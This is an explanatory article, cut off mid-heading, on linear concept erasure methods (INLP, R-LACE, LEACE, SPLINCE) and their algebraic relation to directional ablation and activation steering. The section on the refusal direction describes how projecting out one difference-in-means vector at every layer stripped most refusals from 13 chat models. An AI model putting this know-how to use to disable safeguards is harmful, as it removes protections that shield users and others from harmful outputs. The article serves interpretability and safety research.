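# How concept erasure (INLP, R-LACE, LEACE) relates to directional ablation in language models

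## Removing a concept from a network's activations: INLP and R-LACE

Concept erasure is a family of methods for removing information about one property, such as gender or part of speech, from the vectors a neural network computes while it processes text. Shauli Ravfogel and co-authors developed several of these methods between 2020 and 2023, partly to make classifiers fairer and partly to find out what information language models rely on. Safety researchers later made nearly the same edit for a different reason. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) removed one direction from the internal vectors of 13 open chat models, which then largely stopped refusing harmful requests. By then, bias researchers had learned a good deal about when such an edit removes a concept, what side effects it has and what it leaves behind. How much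 of that theory applies to chat models?

### Activations, linear classifiers and projections

A language model represents each token (a word or a piece of one) as a vector of numbers that changes from layer to layer. The vector at a given layer is the token's activation, written x. In a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, each layer computes something from the vector it receives and adds the result to that vector. This running vector is called the residual stream. Much of the early erasure work used static word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector whatever the context, but the algebra is the same.

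Suppose each activation x has a concept label Z, such as "male" or "female". A linear classifier, or probe, computes a weighted sum of the components of x, using weights w, and predicts the label from whether the sum is above or below a threshold.

In two dimensions this is easy to picture. Each word is a dot on a sheet of paper, with male-associated words mostly on the right and female-associated words mostly on the left. The classifier amounts to a straight line between the two clouds, and w is an arrow at right angles to that line. To disable the classifier, slide every dot parallel to the arrow until all of them lie on one line at right angles to it. Every dot then gets the same score. This is an orthogonal projection:

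x′ = x − (ŵ·x)ŵ = (I − ŵŵᵀ)x

Here ŵ is w scaled to length one and I is the identity matrix. The formula measures the removed component from the origin. Directional ablation, the edit Arditi and colleagues used, has the same form with a different ŵ.

### From hand-picked directions to linear guardedness

At first, people chose the direction to remove. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) took ten word pairs that differ mainly in gender, such as she/he and mother/father, and computed each pair's difference vector. They kept the top principal component of these differences, the direction that accounts for most of their variation. They projected it out of every word that should be neutral, such as "nurse", and adjusted the gendered pairs so that each neutral word was equally far from both members of a pair.

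This removed less gender information than it seemed to. In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) clustered the edited embeddings of the 1,000 most gendered words into two groups without using labels. The groups matched the words' original gender association 92.5% of the time, compared with 99.9% before the edit. A nonlinear classifier trained on 1,000 words predicted the gender association of 4,000 others with 88.88% accuracy. Gonen and Goldberg concluded that the gender direction can measure a word's gender association but does not determine it.

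*Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) defines a target for erasure that does not depend on a named direction. A set of activations is *guarded* for Z with respect to a family of classifiers if no classifier in the family can predict Z from the activations better than always guessing the most common label. When the family contains all linear classifiers, the set is *linearly guarded*. *LEACE* (2023), which presents a later erasure method, restates this definition in terms of prediction loss instead of accuracy and ties it to the class means. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) still treats linear guardedness as the central notion of linear concept erasure.

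### INLP

Ravfogel and colleagues reach this state with Iterative Nullspace Projection (INLP). A classifier's nullspace is the set of vectors that its weights map to zero.

1. Train a linear classifier to predict Z from the activations.
2. Project all the activations onto the classifier's nullspace, which makes its weights useless.
3. Train a fresh classifier on the projected activations and project again.
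4. Stop when a new classifier does no better than guessing, and combine all the projections into one matrix P.

One round is usually too few, as a made-up example shows. Suppose two equally large, normally distributed clouds of points have means 2 units apart horizontally. Within each cloud, both coordinates have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.5, so the clouds tilt up to the right. The best linear classifier compensates for this tilt, so its weights point along (2, −1) rather than the horizontal (1, 0). Projecting out (2, −1) leaves the means 0.89 units apart, and a second classifier is about 65% accurate, compared with 88% for the first and 50% for chance. A second round removes the one remaining dimension, which leaves no information about either coordinate. Projecting out the horizontal direction would have brought the means together in one step and kept the vertical coordinate intact.

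For a two-class label, the product of the projections from each round is itself a projection, though this is not true of products of projections in general. When gradient descent starts from zero weights on a convex loss, the second classifier's weights are a linear combination of the activations it trained on. Those activations already lack the direction ŵ₁, so ŵ₂ is orthogonal to ŵ₁. The same holds for every later round, so after n rounds P = I − ŵ₁ŵ₁ᵀ − … − ŵₙŵₙᵀ. Each round removes at most one dimension. The damage to the rest of the space is also bounded, because one round changes the distance between two vectors by no more than the difference between their components along the removed direction.

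For their main test Ravfogel and colleagues used GloVe, a standard set of word embeddings. They took the 7,500 most male-associated and the 7,500 most female-associated words, as measured along the he-minus-she direction, added 7,500 neutral words, and ran 35 rounds. Beforehand a linear classifier separated male from female words with 100% accuracy. Afterwards it scored 49.3%, which is chance. A small nonlinear network with one hidden layer still recovered gender with 85.0% accuracy. INLP targets linear classifiers only, so this does not contradict the method's aim, but it does mean that most of the information was still in the vectors. (Another nonlinear classifier, a support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel, scored at chance, so a single failed attempt at nonlinear recovery proves little.)

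The labels in this experiment came from the he-minus-she direction, but removing that direction is not enough to stop a linear classifier from predicting them, because many other directions correlate with the same labels. Linear accuracy was 54.4% after ten rounds of INLP and 80.7% after removing ten hand-picked pair differences. This comparison may somewhat favor INLP, because its classifiers separated three classes. A three-class linear classifier normally has three weight vectors, so ten rounds could have removed more than ten directions.

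### R-LACE

Ravfogel and colleagues inferred from these results that gender occupies dozens to hundreds of directions in the embedding space. Two years later a partly different team showed that this was an artefact of how INLP picks them. Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, stopped removing whatever the current best classifier used and searched directly for the projection that leaves the best possible classifier worst off. They wrote this as a minimax game:

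min over θ, max over P, of Σₙ ℓ(yₙ, θᵀPxₙ)

The xₙ are the activations, the yₙ their labels, θ the classifier's weights and ℓ the prediction loss. P can be any orthogonal projection that removes k dimensions. The user sets k in advance.

Orthogonal projections do not form a convex set, because the average of two different projections is not a projection. An optimiser that moves in small steps therefore keeps leaving the set. Relaxed Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure (R-LACE) gets its name from relaxing this constraint. It enlarges the set to its convex hull, the Fantope, which contains all symmetric matrices with eigenvalues between 0 and 1 and a fixed eigenvalue sum. A true projection has only zeros and ones as eigenvalues, while an eigenvalue of 0.5 corresponds to a direction that is half removed. The algorithm alternates between gradient steps that improve θ and P, moves P back into the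 Fantope after each update to P, and rounds the result to a true projection at the end.

This alternation is not guaranteed to converge, and it did not converge smoothly in the experiments. R-LACE therefore pauses regularly, trains a classifier to convergence against the current P, and keeps the P that gives the classifier the highest loss. The rounding seems harmless, because in a run with k = 6 the eigenvalues were already close to 0 or 1.

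On GloVe, removing a single direction lowered the accuracy of linear gender prediction to almost 50%. INLP had not reached that level after removing 20 dimensions. The paper also tested activations from BERT, an earlier language model, on the task of predicting a person's profession from a short biography.

| Edit to BERT's activations | Dimensions removed | Gender accuracy (linear) | Profession accuracy |
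|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 99.32% | 79.14% |
| INLP | 1 | 98.98% | 79.09% |
| INLP | 100 | 53.21% | 71.94% |
| R-LACE | 1 | 52.48% | 78.86% |

Always guessing the more common gender would score 53.52%. So removing one well-chosen direction achieved what INLP had needed a hundred to do, and it lowered profession accuracy by 0.3 points instead of 7. However, two kinds of nonlinear classifier still predicted gender from the edited GloVe vectors with more than 90% accuracy. *Kernelized Concept Erasure* (Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues, 2022) then extended the game to several families of nonlinear classifier. This usually hindered classifiers from the same family used in training, but a network with one hidden layer recovered gender with 97% accuracy every time. The paper left nonlinear erasure as an open problem.

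For classification losses, "Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure" finds no formula for the direction the game selects and searches for it numerically. For squared error, the paper proves that the best choice is to project out Xᵀy, where X holds the activations as rows and y the labels. Once Xᵀy is gone, the activations have no covariance with the label, so the classifier can do no better than setting all its weights to zero. No projection can make the classifier do worse than that, because zero weights are always available.

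With two classes Xᵀy has a familiar form. Let p be the share of inputs in class 1, let μ₁ and μ₀ be the two class means, and let δ = μ₁ − μ₀ be the difference-in-means vector. With labels coded 1 and 0, the covariance between activation and label is

pμ₁ − p(pμ₁ + (1 − p)μ₀) = p(1 − p)δ

The removed direction is therefore δ, and the optimal edit is I − δδᵀ/‖δ‖². This is the matrix for directional ablation along a difference-in-means vector, the kind of vector that Arditi and colleagues call the refusal direction. The result holds only if the activations or the labels are centred (have zero mean), a condition the proposition leaves implicit. With uncentred activations and 0/1 labels, Xᵀy points from the origin to the mean of class 1, which can be quite different from δ.

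With squared error, the first round of INLP instead removes the direction of the least-squares weights, (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy. In the two-cloud example, this is the tilted direction (2, −1), while Xᵀy is horizontal. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) classes INLP and R-LACE as "predictive erasure", separate from methods that work from covariances. For squared error this distinction is less sharp, because the direction R-LACE removes is itself a covariance.

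### What the methods were for

One purpose of erasing a concept was to make classifiers fairer. A deep classifier usually ends in a linear layer, so if the activations entering that layer are linearly guarded for gender, the layer cannot use gender. Ravfogel and colleagues froze a trained network, inserted the INLP projection before its last layer and retrained only that layer. On the biographies, with BERT activations, the typical gap between men and women in how often the classifier recognised their true profession fell from 0.184 to 0.095, while profession accuracy fell from 80.9% to 75.2%. They warned that the guarantee does not hold if the classifier after the projection is nonlinear. It therefore does not cover edits to a chat model's early layers, because most of the model comes after them and is nonlinear.

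The other purpose is to test whether a model uses a property, which is closer to what safety researchers do. A probe may be able to read a property from activations even if the model doesn't use it. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) proposed removing the property with INLP and seeing whether the model's behaviour changes. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions, since removing many directions does some damage whichever ones they are. In a second control, they gave the correct labels back to the model and retrained its output layer, to check that the drop in performance came from the missing property.

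They applied this to BERT's final layer and measured how well the model could still predict words. Its accuracy was about 94% without any edit. Removing coarse part-of-speech information lowered it to 61.92%, while removing random directions lowered it only to 89.65%, so BERT apparently relies on parts of speech to predict words. A probe could identify where phrases begin with 85.12% accuracy, yet removing that information slightly improved word prediction. Across the six properties they tested, probe accuracy did not correlate with the effect of removal.

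Elazar and colleagues were cautious about drawing causal conclusions, because INLP removes only linear information and may also remove features that correlate with the label. They also found that information removed at one layer can be recovered at later layers. When they removed part-of-speech information from one of BERT's first seven layers, with the input words visible, probes on later layers recovered most of it, scoring only 6 to 13 points below normal.

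## LEACE and why equal class means are enough

INLP and R-LACE both find a projection by training classifiers and checking what they can still predict. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) replaces this search with a formula, which follows from the theorem that a label is linearly guarded if and only if every class has the same mean activation.

### The theorem and its proof

A linear predictor gives each activation the score wᵀx + b, and a loss function ℓ penalises bad scores. Linear guardedness means that no choice of w and b achieves a lower average loss than the best constant score. This must hold for every loss that is convex in the score, including cross-entropy and squared error.

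Suppose first that the class means are equal. Take any linear predictor and replace each input's score with the average score of its class. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a convex function is at least the function of the average, so this replacement cannot raise the average loss. Because the predictor is linear, the average score of a class is just the score of its class mean. The means are equal, so every input now has the same score, and a constant predictor does at least as well as the original one. In symbols, with μ_Z for the mean of class Z and μ for the overall mean:

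E[ℓ(wᵀx + b, Z)] ≥ E[ℓ(wᵀμ_Z + b, Z)] = E[ℓ(wᵀμ + b, Z)]

For the converse, suppose that no linear predictor beats the best constant under cross-entropy. With two classes, the best constant assigns every input the probability p of belonging to class 1, where p is that class's share of the data. If this is optimal, small changes to the weights cannot help, so the gradient of the loss at w = 0 must be zero. For cross-entropy that gradient is the average of the prediction error times the activation:

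E[(p − Z)x] = pμ − pμ₁ = −p(1 − p)δ

It is zero only if δ = 0, so the class means must be equal. *LEACE* proves the same for any number of classes.

Apart from its sign, this gradient is the covariance between activation and label, so equal class means and zero covariance are the same condition. The gradient is also why a classifier starting from zero weights takes its first step along δ. In a post on difference-in-means vectors, EleutherAI, the research group behind LEACE, proved the stronger result that if a linear predictor beats the best constant predictor, its weights have a positive inner product with δ.

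The theorem is about loss, so a linear classifier can still be accurate when the class means are equal. Suppose two classes are equally large. Every input in class 0 has a score of 0, while in class 1, 90% of inputs score 1 and 10% score −9. Both means are 0, but a threshold at 0.5 classifies 95% of the inputs correctly. Training on a convex loss would not find this classifier, because the inputs at −9 would add too much loss. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* notes a similar gap for measures based on ranking, and adds that the guarantee covers only the data used to fit the eraser. On new data the class means will differ slightly, so a probe may do a little better than chance.

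### One direction is enough for two classes

Now consider an edit of the form x′ = Px + b. The constant b does not affect the covariance with the label, and P simply multiplies it:

Cov(x′, Z) = P Cov(x, Z)

So the edit guards the label exactly when P maps this covariance to zero. For two classes, the condition is Pδ = 0. With k classes, the covariance has one column per class, and EleutherAI showed that each column is a multiple of the difference between that class's mean and the mean of all other inputs. The columns sum to zero, so an eraser needs to remove at most k − 1 directions.

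Erasing a two-class concept therefore never requires removing more than one direction, even if many directions correlate with it. INLP needed to remove dozens because it removed the classifiers' weight directions instead of δ, as in the example of the two tilted clouds. An orthogonal projection that removes a single direction erases the concept only if that direction is δ.

Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) had already proposed this edit in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, calling it Mean Projection. They reasoned that the mean is one of the most characteristic features of a distribution, so making the two class means equal should make the classes hard to separate. On the GloVe gender data, one projection lowered a linear classifier's accuracy to 50.6%, a level INLP took 14 rounds to reach. Mean Projection also disturbed the embeddings less. For 40 randomly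 chosen words, it changed 8 of the 120 nearest neighbours, while INLP changed 43.

INLP scored better than Mean Projection on one test, raising the correlation between the embeddings' word similarities and human judgements from 0.373 to 0.489, compared with 0.385 for Mean Projection. But when Haghighatkhah and colleagues followed Mean Projection with 34 random projections, the correlation rose to 0.478 on average. Most of INLP's advantage therefore seems to have come from removing dimensions in general rather than from removing gender.

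They also warned that a few outliers can pull a class mean away from most of its members, so that Mean Projection leaves the classes easy to separate. This is consistent with the theorem, because they counted misclassifications rather than measuring loss. The example with the score of −9 is one such case. They proposed a variant that uses a multidimensional median and has a worst-case guarantee, but finding the median takes a lot of computation in hundreds of dimensions.

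### The LEACE formula

Many edits satisfy Pδ = 0, including the useless one that sets every activation to zero. LEACE is the edit that satisfies the condition while changing the activations least, as measured by the mean squared distance between x and x′. It has three steps:

1. Subtract the overall mean μ and whiten the result, by multiplying it by W = Σ^(−1/2), where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations.
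2. Project orthogonally to remove the component along Wδ, the whitened difference in means.
3. Unwhiten and add the mean back.

As a formula, with Π for the orthogonal projection onto Wδ, this is

x′ = x − W⁻¹ΠW(x − μ)

(With more classes, Π projects onto all the whitened columns of the covariance. If some directions have no variance, a pseudoinverse replaces the inverse.) For two classes it multiplies out to

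x′ = x − [δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ) / δᵀΣ⁻¹δ] δ

LEACE therefore subtracts only multiples of δ, as Mean Projection does. The two methods differ in the readout vector, which determines how much to subtract. Mean Projection measures an activation along δ, while LEACE measures it along Σ⁻¹δ, the direction of the least-squares weights. In the two-cloud example, LEACE measures along (2, −1) and subtracts along (1, 0).

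This makes LEACE an oblique projection in general. An orthogonal projection moves each point to the nearest point in a given subspace, but linear guardedness doesn't require the activations to end up in any particular subspace, only that δ be mapped to zero.

*LEACE* illustrates this with two coordinates. The first is a fair coin flip, +1 or −1, independent of the label. The label is also +1 or −1, and the second coordinate is the sum of the coin flip and the label. The class means differ only in the second coordinate, so the orthogonal edit sets that coordinate to zero, a mean squared change of 2. The oblique edit replaces it with the coin flip, a mean squared change of 1. Both edits erase the label, but the oblique one uses the first coordinate to keep the part of the second that doesn't depend on the label.

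LEACE replaces each coordinate with its best linear approximation that is uncorrelated with the label. Because each coordinate has its own separate optimum, the weight that the distance measure gives each one does not affect the solution, and the same edit is optimal for every norm that comes from an inner product.

The overall mean stays fixed because shifting all activations by a constant c would add ‖c‖² to the mean squared change without changing their covariance with the label. The best shift is therefore zero, and the reference point of the edit is the overall mean.

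If the label of each input is known when the edit is made, an even smaller change is possible. For two classes, EleutherAI derived the edit x′ = x + (p − Z)δ, which moves each class mean to the overall mean without changing the variation within each class. Because this edit depends on the label, it can add information about the label to the data. In preliminary experiments, networks trained from scratch on the edited data often extracted the concept better than networks trained on the original data. Standard LEACE cannot add such information, because it computes x′ from x alone.

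### Tests on BERT

*LEACE* repeated the biography experiment with BERT's activations. The method reduced gender prediction to chance with a small edit. R-LACE did nearly as well, but LEACE ran about a hundred times faster. After LEACE, profession accuracy fell from 79.3% to 77.3%, and the gender gap in recognising people's true professions fell from 0.198 to 0.084.

When the researchers refitted the profession classifier on the edited activations, accuracy recovered to 78.1%, but the gap widened again to 0.158. This is probably because LEACE equalises the means of men and women overall, not within each profession. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* proves that, for a two-class task associated with the erased label, edited activations that still carry a linear task signal cannot be linearly guarded both overall and within each task class. In tests on 85 pairs of facial attributes, information about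 the erased attribute remained within task classes for all four image models after LEACE.

The new methods also changed the results of amnesic probing. To erase 18 part-of-speech tags from one BERT layer, LEACE reduced the rank of the activations by 17. INLP reduced it by 360, and a classifier could still predict the tags better than by guessing the most common one. The methods also gave different results for where the information matters, with INLP doing the most damage at layer 6 and LEACE at layer 11. The LEACE result is easier to interpret because INLP removes so much more.

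Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) reran the fuller version of the test in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*. They removed three grammatical properties from BERT, again with random directions as a control. Each cell in the table gives BERT's accuracy at predicting words after removing the property, then after the random control. BERT's accuracy without any edit was about 94%.

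| Method | Syntactic dependency | Fine part of speech | Coarse part of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 8.74% / 4.67% | 14.6% / 4.86% | 72.95% / 90.21% |
| Mean Projection | 79.49% / 93.98% | 65.39% / 93.85% | 86.87% / 94.05% |
| LEACE | 86.82% / 93.71% | 70.96% / 94.01% | 90.18% / 93.95% |

With INLP, removing random directions did more harm than removing the property in two of the three cases, so we can't tell from those results whether BERT uses the property. With the other two methods, removing the property always did more harm, but the effects are much smaller than with INLP. For coarse part of speech, the original study reported a fall of about 32 points, while with LEACE the fall was about four. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues consider Mean Projection and LEACE about equally good and recommend starting with Mean Projection because it takes less compute. However, LEACE preserved more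 of BERT's accuracy in all three cases, as expected, since it changes activations least.

### Concept scrubbing: erasing at every layer

Later layers can recover information removed at an earlier one, so a natural response is to erase the concept at every layer, which the *LEACE* paper calls concept scrubbing. Doing this with INLP damages the model so much that it outputs gibberish, but LEACE makes it feasible.

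Concept scrubbing fits its erasers in layer order because editing one layer changes the activations at all later layers, so an eraser fitted to the unedited model may miss some of the concept. It fits an eraser at the first layer, applies it, runs the edited activations through to the next layer and fits the next eraser there.

*LEACE* used this to remove part-of-speech information from two families of language models, LLaMA and Pythia. It compared LEACE with spectral attribute removal (SAL), an orthogonal projection that, for two classes, is the same as Mean Projection. Both methods satisfy the condition for linear guardedness, but SAL ignores correlations between features and measures from the origin instead of the mean. The table gives the models' prediction loss in bits per byte of text, where lower is better. The last column is the loss from predicting each token from its overall frequency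 alone.

| Model | No edit | Random erasure | LEACE | SAL | Frequencies only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 3.53 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

Erasing the same number of random dimensions had almost no effect, so the models seem to depend on what LEACE removed. It is harder to say how much they depend on parts of speech specifically. *LEACE* argues that SAL would have overstated the effect because it damages other features too. LEACE may have the same problem on Pythia 12B, which did worse after scrubbing than a predictor that ignores context. Losing grammatical categories alone shouldn't do that, so the later layers probably also malfunctioned because their inputs were unlike any in training.

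Unlike orthogonal projections, oblique ones can also make activations longer. At certain layers of some models, concept scrubbing made the activations grow without limit until the computation failed. Blending LEACE's matrix with the orthogonal one, using just enough of the latter to stop the total variance from growing, fixed this. The blend still erases the concept because both matrices send δ to zero, and so does any weighted average of them.

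Equal class means don't rule out nonlinear information. For example, two classes with equal means can still differ in their variances, and a nonlinear layer can detect the difference. *MANCE* (Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar, 2026) therefore uses LEACE only as a first stage. Its strongest method then removes the main difference between the classes' covariances, and repeatedly trains a nonlinear classifier and edits the activations against it.

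### SPLINCE: protecting a second label

LEACE keeps the total change small, but it has no constraint that protects the information a user wants to keep. If gender and profession are correlated, removing the gender difference also removes some of the profession signal. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) adds such a constraint in a method called SPLINCE, which reduces the covariance with the unwanted label to zero and leaves the covariance with a chosen task label unchanged. For two-class labels, this means Pδ = 0 and Pτ = τ, where τ is the difference in means for the task. Among the edits that meet both conditions, SPLINCE uses the one that changes the activations least, which is again an oblique projection. Holstege and colleagues report that it preserved more task information than earlier methods on benchmarks that include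 the biographies.

For a two-class label, LEACE and SPLINCE both remove only δ, so they leave a linear classifier the same information. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* points out that such a classifier, if retrained to its optimum without regularisation, makes identical predictions after either edit. The choice between them can matter when the rest of the network stays frozen, as when someone edits a language model's activations while it runs.

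SPLINCE also cannot separate two labels whose mean differences are parallel, since no matrix can both delete a direction and keep it. It can separate labels whose mean differences are nearly parallel, but only by stretching some vectors. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) shows that if the cosine between two directions is ρ, any linear map that deletes one and preserves the other must stretch some vectors by a factor of at least 1/√(1 − ρ²), which is about 2.3 for a cosine of 0.9 and about 7 for 0.99.

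## Directional ablation and steering as edits along the same vector

Arditi and colleagues edited chat models to learn how the models come to refuse requests, not to hide a label from a classifier. But they used the difference between two class means, and one of their two edits has the same formula as Mean Projection.

### The refusal direction

Their two classes were harmful and harmless instructions, with 128 of each. They ran each model on these prompts, recorded the residual stream at the tokens between the end of the instruction and the start of the answer, and subtracted the harmless mean from the harmful mean to get δ. This gives a different δ for every layer and token position. They kept the one that worked best on a second set of prompts, where it had to change refusal in both directions without changing much else. With r = δ/‖δ‖, the two edits are

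directional ablation: x′ = x − r rᵀx

activation addition: x′ = x + δ

Ablation applies at every layer and token. Addition applies at every token, but only at the layer that δ came from.

The 13 chat models came from five families and had 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Without any edit, they refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. Ablation removed most of these refusals, and in Llama-3 8B the share of answers containing a stock refusal phrase fell from 95% to 1%. Adding the vector made the models refuse harmless requests. After ablation, scores on most standard tests fell by less than 1% on average, but all 13 models lost between 1.0 and 5.9 points on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. The effect on refusal depended on the system prompt. With its default prompt, which asks for safe answers, the ablated 70-billion-parameter Llama-2 gave harmful answers to only 4.4% of the requests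 in another test.

The prompts used to compute δ are labeled by whether they are harmful, not by whether the model refuses them. The unedited models refused almost all the harmful prompts and few of the harmless ones, so the two labels nearly coincide in this data and a difference in means cannot separate them. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that their "refusal direction" might represent harm or danger instead.

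Arditi and colleagues borrowed little from the erasure literature. They credit an EleutherAI post for the difference-in-means technique, and they cite INLP, LEACE and Mean Projection in one sentence, as evidence that treating features as linear works well for erasing concepts. They do not cite R-LACE, although Ravfogel and colleagues had already derived the same projection for squared error in the R-LACE paper. The two fields differ more in how they judge an edit. Erasure researchers train a new classifier on the edited activations, while Arditi and colleagues looked at the model's answers.

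### One formula for the two-class erasers

An affine edit x′ = Px + b erases a two-class label exactly when Pδ = 0. Suppose the edit should remove only one dimension, so that P = I − uvᵀ for some vectors u and v. Then

Pδ = δ − (vᵀδ)u

This is zero only if u is a multiple of δ and vᵀδ is not zero. Such an edit can therefore subtract only multiples of δ, but there is a free choice of how to measure the amount. Writing w for the vector that does the measuring, and choosing b so that a point m stays where it is, gives

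x′ = x − δ · wᵀ(x − m) / (wᵀδ)

Here w is the readout vector and m is the reference point. The fraction is 1 higher at the mean of class 1 than at the mean of class 0, so the edit subtracts one more δ from class 1 on average, which makes the two class means equal. This works for any m and any w that is not orthogonal to δ.

- Directional ablation and Mean Projection use w = δ and m = 0. Haghighatkhah and colleagues describe their version as a projection onto the plane through the origin at right angles to the difference in means.
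- LEACE uses w = Σ⁻¹δ, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations, and takes the overall mean as m.
- Affine concept editing, a later method for refusal, takes the harmless mean as m.

INLP does not fit the formula, because it subtracts along its classifier's weights instead of along δ.

For a language model, the guarantee holds only at the layer and token position where δ was measured. Directional ablation removes the same r at every layer and position, but the difference in means varies across them. At other layers and positions, ablation is still a projection, but it may not necessarily make the class means equal.

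### A worked example

In this example, two classes of equal size have means (4, 1) and (6, 1). Within each class, the first coordinate has variance 1, the second has variance 2, and their covariance is 1. The difference between the means is δ = (2, 0), and the overall mean is (5, 1). The covariance matrix of all the data, Σ, has 2 in both diagonal entries and 1 elsewhere, because the gap between the class means adds 1 to the variance of the first coordinate. Σ⁻¹δ therefore points along (2, −1), which is also the direction of the best linear classifier if the classes are normally distributed.

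Ablation replaces the first coordinate with 0. The mean squared change is the average of x₁², which equals the variance of x₁ plus its squared mean, 2 + 25 = 27. Projecting about the overall mean replaces the first coordinate with 5, so the mean squared change is just the variance, 2. LEACE replaces it with 5 + (x₂ − 1)/2, the best linear guess of x₁ from x₂, which reduces the mean squared change to 1.5.

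| Edit | Distance between class means afterwards | Mean squared change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 0 |
| Ablation through the origin | 0 | 27 |
| Same projection about the overall mean | 0 | 2 |
| LEACE | 0 | 1.5 |
| One INLP step along (2, −1) | 0.89 | 17.4 |
| Adding δ to every input | 2 | 4 |
| Adding δ to class 0 only | 0 | 2 |

The reference point accounts for 25 of the 25.5 units of difference between ablation and LEACE, and the readout vector accounts for the other 0.5. In general, measuring from the origin instead of the overall mean adds the square of the overall mean's component along δ. This extra shift is the same for every input, so it doesn't affect what a retrained linear classifier can do. But it can greatly affect later layers, which were trained on activations in their original position.

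The INLP step leaves the same gap as in the earlier two-cloud example, and it changes the activations far more than LEACE does. If it were applied about the overall mean, it would change them by only 1.2, less than LEACE does, but the gap would be just as large.

### When ablation and LEACE coincide

*MidSteer* (Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues, 2026) proves that directional ablation is a special case of LEACE. If the activations have zero mean and identity covariance, ablating the unit-length δ is the affine edit that erases the label with the least mean squared change. The proof substitutes these conditions into the LEACE formula, where whitening then has no effect and the constant term is zero, leaving the projection I − δδᵀ/‖δ‖².

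The common formula shows that weaker conditions are enough. The readout vectors agree whenever Σ⁻¹δ is parallel to δ, meaning that an activation's component along δ is uncorrelated with its components perpendicular to δ. The reference points have the same effect on the edit whenever the overall mean has no component along δ. The worked example meets neither condition, because its two coordinates are correlated and its overall mean lies 5 units along δ. A chat model's activations need not satisfy either condition.

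Gaintseva and colleagues also multiply the subtracted term by a strength β, which changes the difference in means from δ to (1 − β)δ. Setting β = 1 erases the label, and β = 2 swaps the two class means. They prove that the swap based on LEACE is again the least-change edit of its kind, and that the ordinary reflection x − 2r rᵀx equals it under the same two conditions.

One test edited the outputs of Llama-2 7B's attention layers to try to replace toxicity with helpfulness. Another language model rated from 0 to 10 how well the edited model kept to four unrelated topics. At strength 5, the orthogonal edit lowered this rating from 8.46 to 3.11, while the rating with the LEACE version was 8.47. The LEACE version also reduced measured toxicity from 0.371 to 0.346, but the orthogonal edit did not reduce it. At strength 3, the ratings were almost the same, at 8.45 and 8.47. In this test, taking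 correlations into account protected unrelated content only when the edit went far beyond erasure.

Estimating a covariance matrix requires more data than estimating two means. Gaintseva and colleagues used 50,000 samples to estimate theirs. The 256 prompts that Arditi and colleagues used are enough to estimate two means, but they cannot give a full-rank covariance matrix in thousands of dimensions.

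### Adding the vector does not erase the label

Activation addition uses the same δ but does not remove the label information. In the example, adding δ to every input moves the class means to (6, 1) and (8, 1), which are still 2 apart. Like any constant shift, this leaves the inputs' covariance with the label unchanged, and a linear classifier is as accurate as before once its threshold is adjusted.

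The rest of the model keeps the same weights and doesn't adjust its threshold, so a harmless prompt whose activation has moved to where harmful ones usually lie can trigger a refusal. An edit can therefore control behaviour without erasing anything. An edit can also erase the difference between two classes without controlling behaviour, because erasure doesn't specify which class's behaviour the model should then show.

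Arditi and colleagues compared ablation with subtracting δ from every activation. On harmful requests to Llama-3 8B, both lowered the rate of refusal phrases to 1%. On harmless prompts, the model's prediction loss on answers it had written before the edit rose from 0.195 to 0.213 with ablation and to 0.441 with subtraction. Subtraction raised this loss more than ablation did in all 13 models.

One possible reason is that subtraction moves every activation, including those of harmless prompts, by the full length of δ, whereas ablation moves each one only by its component along δ. If harmless activations have a component near zero, ablation hardly changes them and moves the harmful ones towards them. Arditi and colleagues give the same explanation and support it with a plot of Gemma 7B's activations. In the worked example, however, both classes are far from the origin, so ablation would be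 the larger edit.

### Why steer along the difference in means?

If we knew the weights β of the linear predictor a model uses, the most efficient direction to steer along would be β itself. In practice β is unknown, and the labels may be noisy or describe a slightly different concept from the one the model uses. EleutherAI therefore looked for the direction that is safest in the worst case, assuming only that the model's predictor beats the best constant guess on the available labels.

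Every such predictor has βᵀδ > 0, as mentioned in the previous section, so adding aδ with a > 0 always raises its score, by aβᵀδ. Only the direction of δ guarantees an increase for every allowed predictor. Any other direction has a component orthogonal to δ, and some allowed predictor weights that component negatively enough to make its score fall.

In the worked example, a predictor with weights proportional to (1, 3) is about 58% accurate, so it carries some information about the label, and with suitable scaling it meets EleutherAI's condition. Steering along the best classifier's weights, (2, −1), lowers this predictor's score, because 1·2 + 3·(−1) = −1, while steering along δ raises it.

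The guarantee covers the sign of the effect, not its size. EleutherAI calls such an edit successful in a "minimal sense". The theorem maximises the smallest possible rate of change, but even along δ that rate can be arbitrarily close to zero. This is because any allowed predictor can be blended with the best constant guess, and since the loss is convex, the blend still beats the constant however small its weights become. The theorem therefore does not determine how far to steer, or whether one multiple of δ is enough to make a model refuse.

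By the same argument, ablation changes the predictor's score by −(rᵀx)(βᵀr), so the score falls for activations with a positive component along δ and rises for those with a negative one. These results apply to a linear predictor that reads the edited activation directly. A chat model's later layers are nonlinear, so the theorem gives a reason to try δ first but doesn't guarantee the same effect.

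### The smallest edit that moves one class onto another

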